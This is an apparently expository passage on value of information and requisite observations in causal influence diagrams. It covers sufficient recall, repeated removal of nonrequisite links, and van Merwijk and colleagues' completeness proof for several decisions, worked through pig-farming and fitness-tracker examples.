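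The second fault is that Nielsen and Jensen's argument shows only dependence on X, not that X is required. They reason that X is required if the probabilities of the variables that determine a relevant utility, given D and what the agent knows, are a function of X. In the weak-signal example, the probability that the state is 1 does depend on X, since it is 0.97 after one signal and 0.69 after the other, but the only optimal rule is to guess 1 every time.

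Nielsen and Jensen only need *some* model where the optimal rule uses X. They assert that one can always be found, but they don't build one for an arbitrary graph. They generalise from several small diagrams and write that this half of their theorem is "apparent from the examples above". In the example for this rule, the observed variable feeds directly into the utility, so there are no forks or colliders to deal with.

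Nielsen and Jensen's attempt was close. Some of their other examples contain a variable that reveals the hidden state only if it matches another variable, so one observation makes another useful, much as the firmware version makes the step count useful. Everitt and colleagues say their proof resembles this attempt more than any other. Nielsen and Jensen's rule is correct for one decision with the corrected conditioning set, but it still needed a proof.

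### Two similar theorems from 2020

Everitt and colleagues credit two 2020 papers with independently discovering the same completeness result after their own 2019 preprint. Both papers use similar graphical tests and rely on exclusive-or, but their theorems differ slightly from Theorem 9.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first released in 2020) studies a learner that copies an expert without seeing the expert's reward, and that may not see everything the expert sees. In the notation used here, the paper shows that the learner can be sure of matching the expert's reward, whatever the model, if and only if some set of its observations d-separates D from U once we delete the arrows out of D. The learner does this by taking each action as often as the expert does given those observations.

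Zhang and colleagues give an example about learning to drive from drone footage. The human driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone only records positions and speeds. In their model, the driver always earns 1, while a learner that perfectly reproduces the driver's recorded behaviour earns 0.5. All the variables are bits, and the reward depends on the exclusive-or of the action, the recorded data and the tail light. The tail light is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the learner can't see it, so here too the missing observation is worth 0.5.

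The two questions are different because the expert might be a bad driver, in which case matching it isn't doing as well as possible. But the tests are closely related. Suppose the expert observes everything the learner observes plus one more variable, and nothing else influences its action. Then the learner can be sure of matching the expert if and only if that extra variable is nonrequisite.

Lee and Bareinboim (2020), in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, come closer to Theorem 9. They allow several decisions, and their Theorem 1 gives a test for whether a set of decisions and observations is "non-redundant". Each decision must have a directed path to utility, and each observation must be d-connected to utility given the other observations for the same decision, after we delete that decision from the graph. With one decision, this amounts to the test for requisite observations.

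Lee and Bareinboim define non-redundant differently. They take a policy, hide an observation, and let the agent go on acting as it did before on average. The observation counts as non-redundant if expected utility changes. The policy doesn't have to be optimal, and the change can be an improvement. In the weak-signal example, an agent that always repeats the signal earns 0.8. If we hide the signal and the agent keeps guessing 1 as often as before, which is 74% of the time, it earns 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 0.69. So hiding the signal changes this agent's expected utility, although the signal's value of information is zero. An agent that adapted to losing the signal would always guess 1 and earn 0.9, more than it earned by repeating the signal.

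However, the model in Lee and Bareinboim's proof shows more than their definition requires. The agent's expected utility is 1 if it uses all of its observations correctly, and 0.5 under any rule that ignores even one of them. This also proves that the criterion for value of information is complete for a single decision. It improves on Theorem 9 in one respect, because every requisite observation has value in the same model. Suppose an agent sees two coins, both with arrows into its utility. To show that the first coin can matter, Everitt and colleagues would make the second one constant. We could instead follow Lee and Bareinboim and give the agent a utility of 1 for naming the exclusive-or of the two coins, and then each coin has a value of 0.5.

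Lee and Bareinboim's result was probably not fully independent, since they cite the 2019 preprint for the case of one decision. The preprint already contained the whole construction with forks and colliders, so it has the better claim to the first correct proof.

### Two copies of one signal

Even if every requisite observation has value in some model, each may have zero value in the model one actually has. For example, the two screens that display the exact step count are both requisite, but an agent that has one gains nothing from the other, even though losing both would lower its expected utility by 0.3. This is consistent with Theorem 9, because the model that the proof constructs for one screen has the same graph but keeps the other screen constant, so the other screen can't substitute for the first.

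This can mislead someone who knows all the probabilities and calculates the value of each observation separately. They would get zero both times, and if they then deleted both links, the agent would have to guess. The safe procedure is to delete one link and then recalculate. The remaining screen is then worth 0.3.

The observations don't have to be identical for this to happen. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a fair bit F, and sees two signals of F that are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they disagree the other 32%. When they disagree, the agent can only guess, so overall it is right 64% + 16% = 80% of the time, the same as with one signal. Each signal is therefore worth nothing to an agent that has the other, though losing both would lower its expected reward by 0.3. If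 the agent gets a third such signal, it can go with the majority and be right 89.6% of the time. Each of the three is then worth 0.096, so adding the third signal makes each of the first two valuable.

For the firmware and the step count, the sum is too high rather than too low. Each is worth 0.5 to a system that has the other, so the two values add up to 1, but a system that loses both only drops from 1 to 0.5.

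## Several decisions: sufficient recall and repeated removal of links

An agent that makes several decisions may forget what it saw and did earlier. Lauritzen and Nilsson use the term "limited-memory influence diagram" for a diagram that allows for this by including an arrow for everything the agent remembers.

Their running example is a farmer who raises a pig for four months and then sells it. The pig may catch a disease. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig, and the farmer decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. The pig sells for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy in the fourth month and 300 if it is ill. It starts out ill with probability 0.1. The test detects 80% of ill pigs and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones.

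| Pig this month | Chance of being ill next month, with injection | Without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ill | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the farmer keeps records, each decision has arrows from all the earlier tests and injections as well as from the current test. If he doesn't, each decision has one arrow, from the current test. The best policy with records earns 729 kroner on average, and the best without them earns 727, so the records are worth only 2 kroner. But keeping records makes the problem much larger. By the third month the farmer has five yes-or-no facts to consider, which gives 32 combinations, and each further month multiplies this number by four.

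*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) points out that one needs imperfect recall to model teams whose members can't tell each other everything, and agents whose policies depend only on what they see now. To model a team with a shared goal, one can treat its members as a single agent and draw an arrow from one member's decision to another's only if the second member learns what the first did.

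However, these diagrams assume that the agent knows which decision it is making. Fox and colleagues call an agent absent-minded if it doesn't. In their example from game theory, a driver earns 0 for taking the first motorway exit, 4 for the second and 1 for neither, and can't tell the exits apart. If she could use a separate rule at each exit, she would earn 4. With one rule for both, the best she can do without randomising is to never exit, which earns 1, but driving on with probability 2/3 at each exit earns 4/3 on average. Randomising can't help in a limited-memory diagram, because each decision has its own rule. With the other rules fixed, some deterministic rule is always at least as good as a random one.

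### Policy nodes and sufficient recall

An agent has perfect recall if we can order its decisions so that at each one it observes all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. An agent often doesn't need to observe this much. Sufficient recall is a weaker condition, under which the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it used earlier.

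The farmer without records doesn't have sufficient recall. After a positive test in the second month, the probability that the pig is ill is 0.75 if his rule in the first month was never to inject, but only 0.57 if it was always to inject. Lauritzen and Nilsson's results show that this difference changes what he should do. The table gives his expected earnings if he injects after a positive test in the third month.

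| Rule in month 1 | Month 2: never inject | Month 2: inject if the test is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Never inject | 724 | 727 |
| Always inject | 655 | 653 |

To detect this from the graph, we give each decision Dᵢ an extra parent Πᵢ, called a policy node, which stands for the choice of decision rule at Dᵢ. If Πⱼ is d-connected to a utility, then in some model the choice of rule at Dⱼ affects what we should expect that utility to be. Policy nodes exist only for this test, and the agent doesn't observe them. As before, Pa(D) is the set of the agent's observations at D, and **U**<sub>D</sub> is the set of utilities downstream of D. A graph has sufficient recall if we can order its decisions D₁, …, Dₙ so that, for every i,

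$$\{\Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_{i-1}\} \perp \mathbf{U}_{D_i} \mid \{D_i\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}(D_i).$$

Van Merwijk and colleagues use this definition under the name solubility. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller 2008, written in 2002) gives an equivalent definition of sufficient recall. In that definition, D relies on another decision D′ if the policy node of D′ is d-connected to **U**<sub>D</sub> given D and its observations. An agent has sufficient recall if its decisions never rely on each other in a cycle.

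Lauritzen and Nilsson's version is slightly stricter, because it requires D and its observations to d-separate **U**<sub>D</sub> from the earlier decisions and observations, not only from the policy nodes. Suppose that D₁ observes X₁ and affects only U₁, while D₂ observes X₂ and affects only U₂. Suppose also that X₁ affects U₂ and X₂ affects U₁. Neither decision affects how the other should be made, so the graph passes the test with policy nodes. It fails the stricter test in either order, because each decision's observation is relevant to the other's utility.

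**Perfect recall implies sufficient recall.** When decisions are ordered by time, perfect recall blocks every path from an earlier policy node Πⱼ to a utility downstream of Dᵢ. Each such path starts with Πⱼ → Dⱼ, and the agent observes Dⱼ when it makes decision Dᵢ. If the path continues forwards from Dⱼ, Dⱼ blocks it. If the path turns back to another parent of Dⱼ, Dⱼ is an open collider, but the agent also remembers that parent, which blocks the path. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013; first published in 2000) proves that perfect recall also implies its stricter version of sufficient recall.

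**Sufficient recall does not imply perfect recall.** If the farmer sees each month whether the pig is ill but remembers nothing, the problem is a fully observed Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the decision in the second month, a path from the first policy node goes through the first injection, and then either forwards to the pig's health in the second month or back to its health in the first. Either way, it can reach later utilities only through the pig's health in the second month, which the farmer observes. The same argument applies to the third month, so the graph has sufficient recall.

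If the farmer sees only the test result, the problem is a partially observed Markov decision process, and an agent without memory fails the condition. In the third month, a path runs from the second policy node to the second injection, on to the pig's health in months three and four, and then to the sale price. The farmer observes none of these nodes, so the path is open. Reordering the decisions doesn't help, because if we put the first or second decision last, its downstream utilities still include the sale price, which the rule for the third month affects.

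We can sometimes restore sufficient recall by adding links from a few past variables to later decisions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) uses a similar d-separation condition to split economic models into stages. In its example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods. In the simplest version, the consumer needs to know only their current bank balance and income to make the second decision. In another version, people get used to high spending, so the more they spent in the first period, the less they enjoy a given amount in the second. First-period spending then affects second-period utility directly as well as through the balance. The condition fails if the consumer sees only the balance and income, but holds if they also remember first-period spending.

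### Solving the last decision first

Sufficient recall allows us to find an optimal policy by backward induction. Nilsson and Lauritzen describe the procedure:

1. Give every decision a rule that picks each action with equal probability.
2. Take the last decision Dₙ in the order and find the best action for each possible set of observations.
3. Fix this rule, so that Dₙ becomes an ordinary chance node.
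4. Repeat for the decision before it, and so on back to the first.

Step 2 works because, given the action and the observations at Dₙ, the earlier policy nodes are d-separated from the utilities downstream of Dₙ. The expected value of those utilities, given that action and those observations, is therefore the same whatever rules the agent used earlier. Dₙ can't affect any other utilities, so the rule we find is best for every combination of earlier rules.

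Suppose the farmer can see whether the pig is ill. An injection costs 100 kroner and raises an ill pig's chance of being healthy next month by 0.4, so it's worth paying for if a healthy pig next month is worth at least 250 kroner more than an ill one. The injection raises a healthy pig's chance by only 0.1, so the difference would have to be at least 1,000 kroner.

| Month | How much more a healthy pig is worth next month | Inject an ill pig? | Value of a healthy pig now | Value of an ill pig now |
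|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 | Yes | 860 | 550 |
| 2 | 310 | Yes | 798 | 605 |
| 1 | 193 | No | 759 | 624 |

We fill in the table from the top, and each row depends only on the rows above it. The farmer should never inject a healthy pig, and should not inject an ill one in the first month. With this policy, he earns 746 kroner on average.

Benthall and Lujan estimate that solving the stages separately reduces the number of cases to check from N₁ × N₂ to about N₁ + kN₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of possible policies for the first and second stages and k is the number of possible situations in between. With a thousand policies in each stage and ten situations, this is about 11,000 cases instead of a million.

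The starting rules should give every action some chance. If the first rule always sends the agent left, then any action counts as equally good in situations that arise only on the right. The procedure might pick a bad one there and then wrongly reject going right. Lauritzen and Nilsson note that two earlier results by Zhang, Qi and Poole are inaccurate because they don't account for this.

Without sufficient recall, one can repeat the same procedure until no change to a single rule helps, but it may stop at a policy that isn't the best. Suppose that two team members each choose 0 or 1 without communicating. The team earns 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both start at 0, neither can improve the result alone, so the procedure stops there. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues,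 2026) reports that this procedure is still the default in Hugin, a commercial program for solving influence diagrams. The paper uses a slower kind of optimisation that finds the best policy with or without sufficient recall.

For the farmer without records, Lauritzen and Nilsson started from a policy of random injections, which earns 644 kroner. Updating the rules for months three, two and one raised this to 667, 690 and then 727. The problem is small enough to check every policy, and 727 is the maximum. They also show how to bound the error when a problem is too large for this check. If the farmer could also see the previous month's health, test result and injection, the graph would have sufficient recall, and backward induction gives a maximum of 732. Adding links never lowers the maximum, so this result alone shows that the policy they found is at most 5 kroner short.

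### Removing links repeatedly

The test for a nonrequisite observation is the same as with one decision, but removing one link can now make another nonrequisite, so we have to repeat the test until no nonrequisite links are left.

Consider a graph with two decisions and these arrows:

- A → D₁, A → D₂ and A → U
- D₁ → B
- B → D₂
- D₂ → U

The agent sees A at both decisions. Its first action influences B, which it sees at the second decision, and only the second action affects U directly. The graph has sufficient recall because A and B block every path from D₁'s policy node to U.

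We start with D₂ and test B by conditioning on D₂ and A. D₂ blocks the path B → D₂ → U, and A blocks B ← D₁ ← A → U. Conditioning on D₂ opens the collider in B → D₂ ← A → U, but A blocks that path too. So B is nonrequisite for D₂. A is requisite because it has a direct arrow to U.

A is also requisite for D₁ at first, because D₁ can affect U through B and D₂, and A has a direct arrow to U. After we delete B → D₂, the only arrow out of D₁ leads to B, which has no outgoing arrows. D₁ can then no longer affect any utility, so A is nonrequisite for D₁, and we delete A → D₁ as well. In the resulting minimal graph, A → D₂ is the only link into a decision.

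The following model helps explain why the second deletion must come after the first. Let A be a fair coin, let B copy D₁, and let U be 1 if D₂ matches A and 0 otherwise.

| Rule at D₁ | Rule at D₂ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Copy B | 1 |
| Always 0 | Copy B | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | Copy A | 1 |

If the agent is committed to copying B at D₂, hiding A from D₁ lowers its expected utility from 1 to 0.5. But the agent doesn't need to copy B, because it can see A directly at D₂. Deleting B → D₂ rules out copying B, the rule that made A useful at D₁, without lowering the maximum expected utility.

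### Why each removal is sound

Suppose X is nonrequisite for D, and we fix the rules of an optimal policy at every decision except D. Each of those other decisions now has a known probability distribution given its parents, so it is a chance node. The resulting diagram has one decision and the same arrows, so X is still nonrequisite. By the soundness theorem for one decision, some rule at D ignores X and does at least as well as the original rule. The policy with this new rule is still optimal, and the agent can follow it without the link X → D. Deleting the link therefore does not change the maximum expected utility.

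This argument shows that a deletion is harmless without assuming sufficient recall, so it applies to the farmer without records as much as to an agent that remembers everything. We do need sufficient recall for backward induction.

The same argument applies to each deletion in turn, so the maximum expected utility is the same in the minimal graph as in the original. We may have deleted a link X → D only after several others, so we must still show that it had zero value of information in the *original* graph. Removing only X → D from the original leaves a graph that contains every link of the minimal graph. Extra links never lower the maximum, so this graph's maximum is at least that of the minimal graph and at most that of the original. Those two are equal, so removing X → D alone does not change the maximum, and X has zero value for D.

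Lauritzen and Nilsson proved in 2001 that a policy that is optimal after nonrequisite links are deleted is also optimal in the original diagram, whether or not the graph has sufficient recall. They proved the same for policies that no change to a single rule can improve. So a program that can find only such policies doesn't introduce new errors by deleting these links first.

### Why the order doesn't affect the result

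Suppose two links are nonrequisite and we delete one. If they lead to different decisions, the other link stays nonrequisite, because deleting an arrow can't open a path. If they lead to the same decision, the deletion also removes an observation from the conditioning set, which could in principle open a path. The intersection property of d-separation rules this out, as it did for a single decision.

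So we can delete the two links in either order and get the same graph. Since the graph has finitely many links, the process must stop, and every sequence of deletions ends at the same minimal graph. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove this for all limited-memory diagrams, with or without sufficient recall.

The order does affect how long the removal takes. With sufficient recall, Nilsson and Lauritzen show that one pass from the last decision to the first is enough, because a later decision doesn't rely on earlier ones, so deleting links into earlier decisions never makes a later decision's observations nonrequisite. In the example above, visiting D₂ and then D₁ removes both links. If we visit D₁ first, we have to return to it after D₂. Without sufficient recall, we may need many passes. Milch and Koller note that in the worst case each pass removes only one link, and they save time by handling each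 group of mutually dependent decisions together.

Deleting nonrequisite links never destroys sufficient recall and can create it. Lauritzen and Nilsson mention a version of the pig problem in which the farmer also sees the previous month's health, injection and test result, except that he learns the first test result in the third month instead of the second. In the second month, he knows whether he injected the pig in the first. Depending on the rule he used to decide on that injection, this may be a clue to the first test result, and so to what he will do in the third month. The graph therefore lacks sufficient recall. But in the third month he knows how healthy the pig was in the second, so the first test result is nonrequisite. Once we delete the link from that result to the third month's decision, the graph has sufficient recall, and backward induction works.

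### Starting from no links

Milch and Koller also consider the opposite procedure, which starts with no information links and adds only the requisite ones. With one agent and sufficient recall, it ends at the same minimal graph. Without sufficient recall, it can miss valuable links.

Suppose the agent sees a fair coin at D₁, and at D₂ it sees only what it did at D₁. It earns 1 if D₂ matches the coin. If we start with no links, adding only the link from the coin to D₁ is useless, because D₁ doesn't affect anything. Adding only the link from D₁ to D₂ is also useless, because D₁ doesn't depend on the coin. But adding both links raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If we start from the full graph instead, both links are requisite, so we keep them.

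In Milch and Koller's example, a film star is avoiding a robot. He chooses a restaurant on each of two nights, a week apart, and would like to pick the same one both times, but on the second night he can't remember where he went on the first. He knows which restaurant sponsored the winning baseball team, and the robot doesn't. Using this knowledge on only one night gains him nothing, but if he goes to the sponsor's restaurant on both nights, his choices match and the robot still can't predict them.

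### Links that remain

Milch and Koller prove that X is nonrequisite for D if and only if, in every model and for all possible rules at the other decisions, D has a best rule that ignores X. This doesn't prove completeness, because when X is requisite, the rules at the other decisions that make it useful for D may be bad ones. In the example with A and B, A is requisite for D₁ in the original graph because the agent might copy B at D₂. But A has no value for D₁ in any model, since the agent can always do as well by using A at D₂.

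Repeated removal deals with that case. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that if the graph has sufficient recall, every link from a chance node to a decision in the minimal graph has value in at least one model.

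## Completeness with several decisions

Theorem 7 of van Merwijk and colleagues shows that repeated removal is complete for links from chance nodes to decisions in graphs with sufficient recall. For such a link X → D, X has positive value of information for D in some model on the graph if and only if the minimal graph still contains X → D.

The "only if" half is Lauritzen and Nilsson's soundness result. Van Merwijk and colleagues published the "if" half in June 2022, the first completeness proof for more than one decision. X must be a chance node because repeated removal is not complete for links that start at an earlier decision.

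Sufficient recall is the more demanding restriction. The theorem assumes that the graph already contains X → D. If the agent doesn't observe X, we can add the link and apply the test, but the enlarged graph must also have sufficient recall, and adding a link can destroy it. In an earlier example, an agent sees a coin at D₁ and only its own first action at D₂. Its graph has sufficient recall without the link from the coin to D₁ but loses it when the link is added, because what the first action reveals about the coin then depends on the rule the agent used to choose that action. Theorem 7 therefore doesn't apply, even though the coin has value for D₁.

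### A later decision can supply the answer

Completeness with one decision came from a single model, in which the agent had to match a hidden bit. Van Merwijk and colleagues use a graph with two decisions, D and then D′, to show why this model is no longer enough. Carey and colleagues retell the example and list what the agent sees at D′. The arrows are:

- X → D, X → D′ and X → U
- D → V
- V → X′ and V → D′
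- Q′ → X′ and Q′ → U
- X′ → D′
- D′ → U

The agent sees X at both decisions. Its first action influences V, which it sees at D′ along with X′. It never sees Q′. Sufficient recall requires the link V → D′. Without it, the path from D's policy node through D → V → X′ ← Q′ → U would be open, because the agent observes the collider X′ at D′.

Without Q′ and X′, this is the earlier graph with X in place of A and V in place of B. In that graph we could delete V → D′ and then X → D, so X had no value for D. With Q′ and X′ added, V is requisite for D′, because the path V → X′ ← Q′ → U is open once the agent sees X′. Repeated removal now deletes nothing. By Theorem 7, X therefore has value for D in some model, and the task is to find one.

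The single-decision model doesn't work when the control path contains another decision. Suppose the info path is X → U and the control path is D → V → D′ → U. The model is then the one we used for A and B, where U is 1 if D′ matches X. The agent can ignore V and copy X at D′, so X has no value for D. Since we can't force a decision to copy anything, we have to give the agent an incentive to pass V along at D′.

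### Two hidden bits

Let Q′ consist of two independent fair bits, numbered 0 and 1, and write Q′[i] for bit number i. V copies D as before, and X′ shows the agent only bit number V, so X′ = Q′[V]. At D′, the agent names a number i and a bit j. Its utility is

$$U = \mathbf{1}\{\,j = Q'[i]\,\} + \mathbf{1}\{\,i = X\,\},$$

where each term is 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The agent earns 1 for stating one of the hidden bits correctly, and another 1 if the number of that bit matches the coin X.

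If the agent sees X at D, it can choose D = X. Then V = X, so at D′ it sees the hidden bit whose number is X. It names that number and that bit, so both terms of the utility are positive and sum to 2, the most that any policy could achieve.

If the agent doesn't see X at D, its first action is independent of X under any policy, so V matches X half the time. At D′ the agent sees X, V and the bit Q′[V]. It can either name V and give the bit it saw, or name X and guess the bit if V differs from X.

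| Case | Probability | Utility from naming V | Expected utility from naming X | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = X | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| V ≠ X | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

When V and X differ, naming V earns 1 for the bit and nothing for the number. Naming X earns 1 for the number, and the agent guesses the other bit correctly half the time. So without X the agent can earn at most 1.75 on average, and the value of X for D is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25. Van Merwijk and colleagues state only that the best average without X is below 2, which is enough for the theorem.

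The value of X for D depends on the reward for a correct bit. If this reward is w instead of 1, the agent without X at D prefers guessing when w is below 2 and reporting the bit it saw when w is above 2. The value of X for D is w/4 for w up to 2, and 0.5 for larger w. At w = 0, only the reward for matching X remains, which is the model that failed.

Reusing the exclusive-or model from the single-decision proof, with Q′ a single bit and X′ = V ⊕ Q′, would not make the agent's answer at D′ depend on what it had done at D. The agent would need V at D′ to work out Q′, but it could then report Q′ correctly and name X as the number, whatever V was. With two numbered bits, the agent can be sure of only one, and its first action determines which. If it names a number other than V, it cannot report the bit it knows.

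### Systems of paths

The general proof builds models like this for any number of decisions. It starts from the paths used in the single-decision proof. For an information link X → D, van Merwijk and colleagues define a system as a control path and an info path that end at the same utility U, together with a shortest directed path to D from each collider on the info path.

Every link in the minimal graph has a system, because all of those links are requisite. Repeated removal may have deleted other links into D from the original graph, so the agent may observe more at D than the minimal graph shows. These extra observations can't block the info path. If one of them were the middle node of a chain or fork on the path, the part of the path from it to U would have made it requisite, and its link would not have been deleted.

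Let Q be the last fork on the info path, whose value the agent had to work out in the single-decision proof. With several decisions, other decisions may lie on the paths. Sufficient recall places three limits on where they can be and how much the agent can learn from them.

First, no decision lies on the info path between X and Q, or on a path from a collider to D. Such a decision would lead to D and so come before it. Its policy node would then have an open path to U along the rest of the info path, given everything the agent knows at D, which sufficient recall rules out. X itself may be a decision in some of the systems that the proof adds later.

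Any other decision D′ in the system must lie on the control path or between Q and U. Both D and D′ then lead to U, so one of them must come later in the order that sufficient recall provides. D can't be the later one, because the directed path from D′ to U is open given what the agent knows at D, and the best choice at D could therefore depend on the rule at D′. So D′ comes later, and its observations block every directed path from D to U. The control path must pass through one of these observations, which makes D′ a descendant of D.

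The last restriction is that the agent observes at D every node of the system that it observed at an earlier decision. Otherwise, it could encode a hidden fork in its earlier action and read the answer from that action at D.

### Trees of systems

In the two-decision example, the control path for X → D is D → V → D′ → U. This path contains a second information link, V → D′, which needs its own system. The second system has control path D′ → U and info path V → X′ ← Q′ → U, with a collider at X′ that the agent observes directly. The two hidden bits at Q′ belong to this second system.

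In general, we start with a system for X → D, which is the root of the tree. For each information link on the root system's paths, we add a child system. We repeat this for each new system until every information link on every path has its own system.

Sufficient recall guarantees that this process ends. The decision in a child system is always a descendant of the decision in its parent system, so each branch of the tree moves to later decisions, and there are only finitely many. Without sufficient recall, the system for D could require one for D′ that required another for D.

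The tree also shows why we must remove nonrequisite links before looking for a model. In the graph with A and B, the link A → D₁ initially has a control path and an info path. But the control path passes through B → D₂, which is nonrequisite and so has no system. We can't reward the agent for passing B along, and A has no value for D₁.

Two systems may share a node, as the two in the example share U. With many decisions, one node may lie on several paths and need to do something different on each. The model is much easier to design if every system has its own nodes, so van Merwijk and colleagues change the graph.

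### Diagram homomorphisms

Changing the graph is useful only if a valuable observation in the new graph is also valuable in the original. Suppose that each node N of a new graph G′ is a copy of some node h(N) in the original graph G. The map h is a diagram homomorphism if it meets four conditions:

1. A copy has the same type as its original: chance, decision or utility.
2. If G′ has an arrow A → B, then G has an arrow h(A) → h(B), or A and B are copies of the same node.
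3. If D is a decision and G has a link h(N) → h(D), then G′ has the link N → D.
4. If two decisions are copies of the same decision, G′ has an arrow from one to the other.

We can turn any model on G′ into a matching model on G. The value of each node in G is the list of its copies' values, except that the value of a utility node is their sum. A node without copies is constant. By condition 2, each item in a node's list depends only on copies of the node's parents and on other items in the same list, so the model fits G.

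Conditions 3 and 4 give the agent the same information in both models. At a decision in G, the agent sees all the copies of each parent, because they are part of that parent's value. Condition 3 gives it the same observations in G′. If a decision has two copies, condition 4 lets the agent see its action at one copy when it chooses at the other. It can then coordinate the two actions as well as if it chose them together, even if it randomises. So each policy on G′ corresponds to exactly one policy on G, with the same expected utility.

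The fitness tracker shows what goes wrong without condition 3. Suppose we dropped the link from the distance estimate to the recommended intake, and then chose a model where the step count and the estimate both copy activity. The step count would be worth 0.5 in the new graph but nothing in the original, because there the system could read the activity level from the estimate.

Now suppose that a copy of X has positive value for a copy of D in some model on G′. Hiding X from the agent at D in the original graph corresponds to deleting *every* link in G′ from a copy of X to a copy of D. That is at least as bad for the agent as deleting the one link we know to be valuable. Writing "best" for the highest attainable expected utility,

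$$\begin{aligned}
\text{best in } G &= \text{best in } G' \\
&> \text{best in } G' \text{ without the one valuable link} \\
&\geq \text{best in } G' \text{ without any copy of } X \to D \\
&= \text{best in } G \text{ without } X \to D.
\end{aligned}$$

So X has positive value for D in the original graph. The argument doesn't use sufficient recall.

### Copying and pruning

The proof changes the graph by copying nodes and pruning arrows. Each change gives a homomorphism, and so does any series of them. When we copy nodes, every copy of A gets an arrow to every copy of B if the original graph has an arrow A → B. We also add an arrow between any two copies of the same chance or decision node. When we prune, we delete arrows into chance and utility nodes, which is harmless because an arrow permits dependence without requiring it. We can't prune information links, because the agent decides whether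 to ignore an observation.

The fitness diagram without the distance estimate gives a small example. Activity F influences the step count X and fitness U, and the system sees X before choosing the intake D. We make a copy O of the step count, with an arrow X → O, and then prune the arrow F → X. The system sees both X and O.

| | Original graph | New graph |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | F → X, F → U, X → D, D → U | F → O, X → O, F → U, X → D, O → D, D → U |
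| Info path from X | X ← F → U | X → O ← F → U |
| Value of X in the model | A random bit, together with that bit ⊕ F | A random bit |
| Best with X → D | 1 | 1 |
| Best without X → D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new graph has the same form as the earlier one in which X was the firmware version and O the step count, so we can reuse that graph's model, where O = X ⊕ F and X is worth 0.5. To apply this model to the original graph, we let the step count be two bits, the values of X and O. Its distribution depends only on activity, as the original graph requires. A system that sees both bits can combine them to find F, and a system that sees neither has to guess, so the step count is worth 0.5 in the original graph too.

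Later steps of the proof need the new graph to have sufficient recall. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that a homomorphism guarantees this if the original graph has sufficient recall. If two decisions in the new graph are copies of different originals, any open path that violated the condition would correspond to one in the original graph. If they are copies of the same decision, condition 4 is essential, because without an arrow between them, the best choice at either copy could depend on the rule at the other, and no ordering of the decisions would satisfy sufficient recall.

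### Normal form

Van Merwijk and colleagues use these tools in four steps to give each system its own nodes, and they say that the resulting tree is in normal form.

1. Build a tree of systems for X → D, using only links from the minimal graph.
2. Make a separate copy of each node for every position that it has in the tree.
3. If an info path starts with an arrow into its first node X, as in X ← N, make a copy O of X and start the path with X → O ← N instead.
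4. Prune every arrow that touches the tree but is not on one of its paths, except for information links and arrows that touch only the root's X and D.

Some overlap between paths has to remain. The info path and control path of a system must end at the same utility node. Each collider on the info path also begins its own path to D. The two ends of an information link inside the tree lie on a path of the parent system and are also the X and D of the child system.

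In the two-decision example, step 2 splits U into two utility nodes. One rewards naming a number that matches X, and the other rewards naming a correct bit. When we carry the model back to the original graph, we add the two utilities to get the single utility in the formula above.

Step 3, our change to the step count, is needed because the X of a child system also lies on a path of its parent system, and that path usually has an arrow into X. If the child's info path began with another arrow into X, X would be a collider. The agent observes X, so the collider would be open and information could pass between the two systems. After step 3, the info path starts with an arrow out of X. X is then a chain or fork, and observing it blocks the path.

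In the published drawing of the two-decision example, van Merwijk and colleagues let X′ hold both V and the hidden bit. As in the two-bit step count, one node carries a message from the parent system and a bit that the agent can interpret only by using that message.

### The general model

We can now choose a model for the graph in normal form. In each system, let x be the value of X.

| Part of the system | What the model does there |
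|---|---|
| X in the root system | Fair random bit |
| Fork | String of fair random bits, one for each possible value of X |
| First collider | Picks out bit number x of the next fork |
| Every other collider | Exclusive-or, bit by bit, of the two strings that reach it |
| Other chance nodes on the paths | Copy the message from the node before |
| Utility | 1 if the agent has named a bit of Q correctly, 0 otherwise |
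| Nodes outside the tree | Constant |

Decisions outside the tree have only one available action, so the agent can't use them to send itself messages.

Call the forks after X F₁, …, Fₙ, where Fₙ is Q, and let O₁, …, Oₙ be the agent's observations of the colliders. Then O₁ is the single bit F₁[x], and each later Oᵢ is the whole string Fᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Fᵢ. The agent can take bit number x of each of these strings and combine them:

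$$O_1 \oplus O_2[x] \oplus \cdots \oplus O_n[x] = F_1[x] \oplus (F_1[x] \oplus F_2[x]) \oplus \cdots \oplus (F_{n-1}[x] \oplus F_n[x]) = Q[x].$$

Everything cancels except bit number x of Q. The agent's task in the system is to report x and this bit. If the info path has no colliders, it runs forwards from X to U, and the agent only has to report x.

The strings can become very long. If X can take four values, Q needs four bits. If a later decision lies between Q and U, the agent has to pass on all four bits at that decision. Four bits can take sixteen values, so the child system for that decision needs strings of sixteen bits.

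### What the agent can work out

The agent should be able to learn bit number x of Q and nothing else about Q. If it could work out the other bits, it could report one of those and receive the reward without revealing x. Observations from outside the system could make this possible, because after the copying the agent may see many nodes of other systems at D.

Van Merwijk and colleagues rule this out with a result they call subtree independence. The result conditions on the agent's observations at D from within the system and on the nodes through which the agent observes colliders in the systems below it. Given these, the rest of what the agent sees at D is d-separated from the system's hidden forks, including Q. In the two-decision example, the agent sees X at D′ although X belongs to the root system, but given V and X′, it can learn nothing about Q′ from X.

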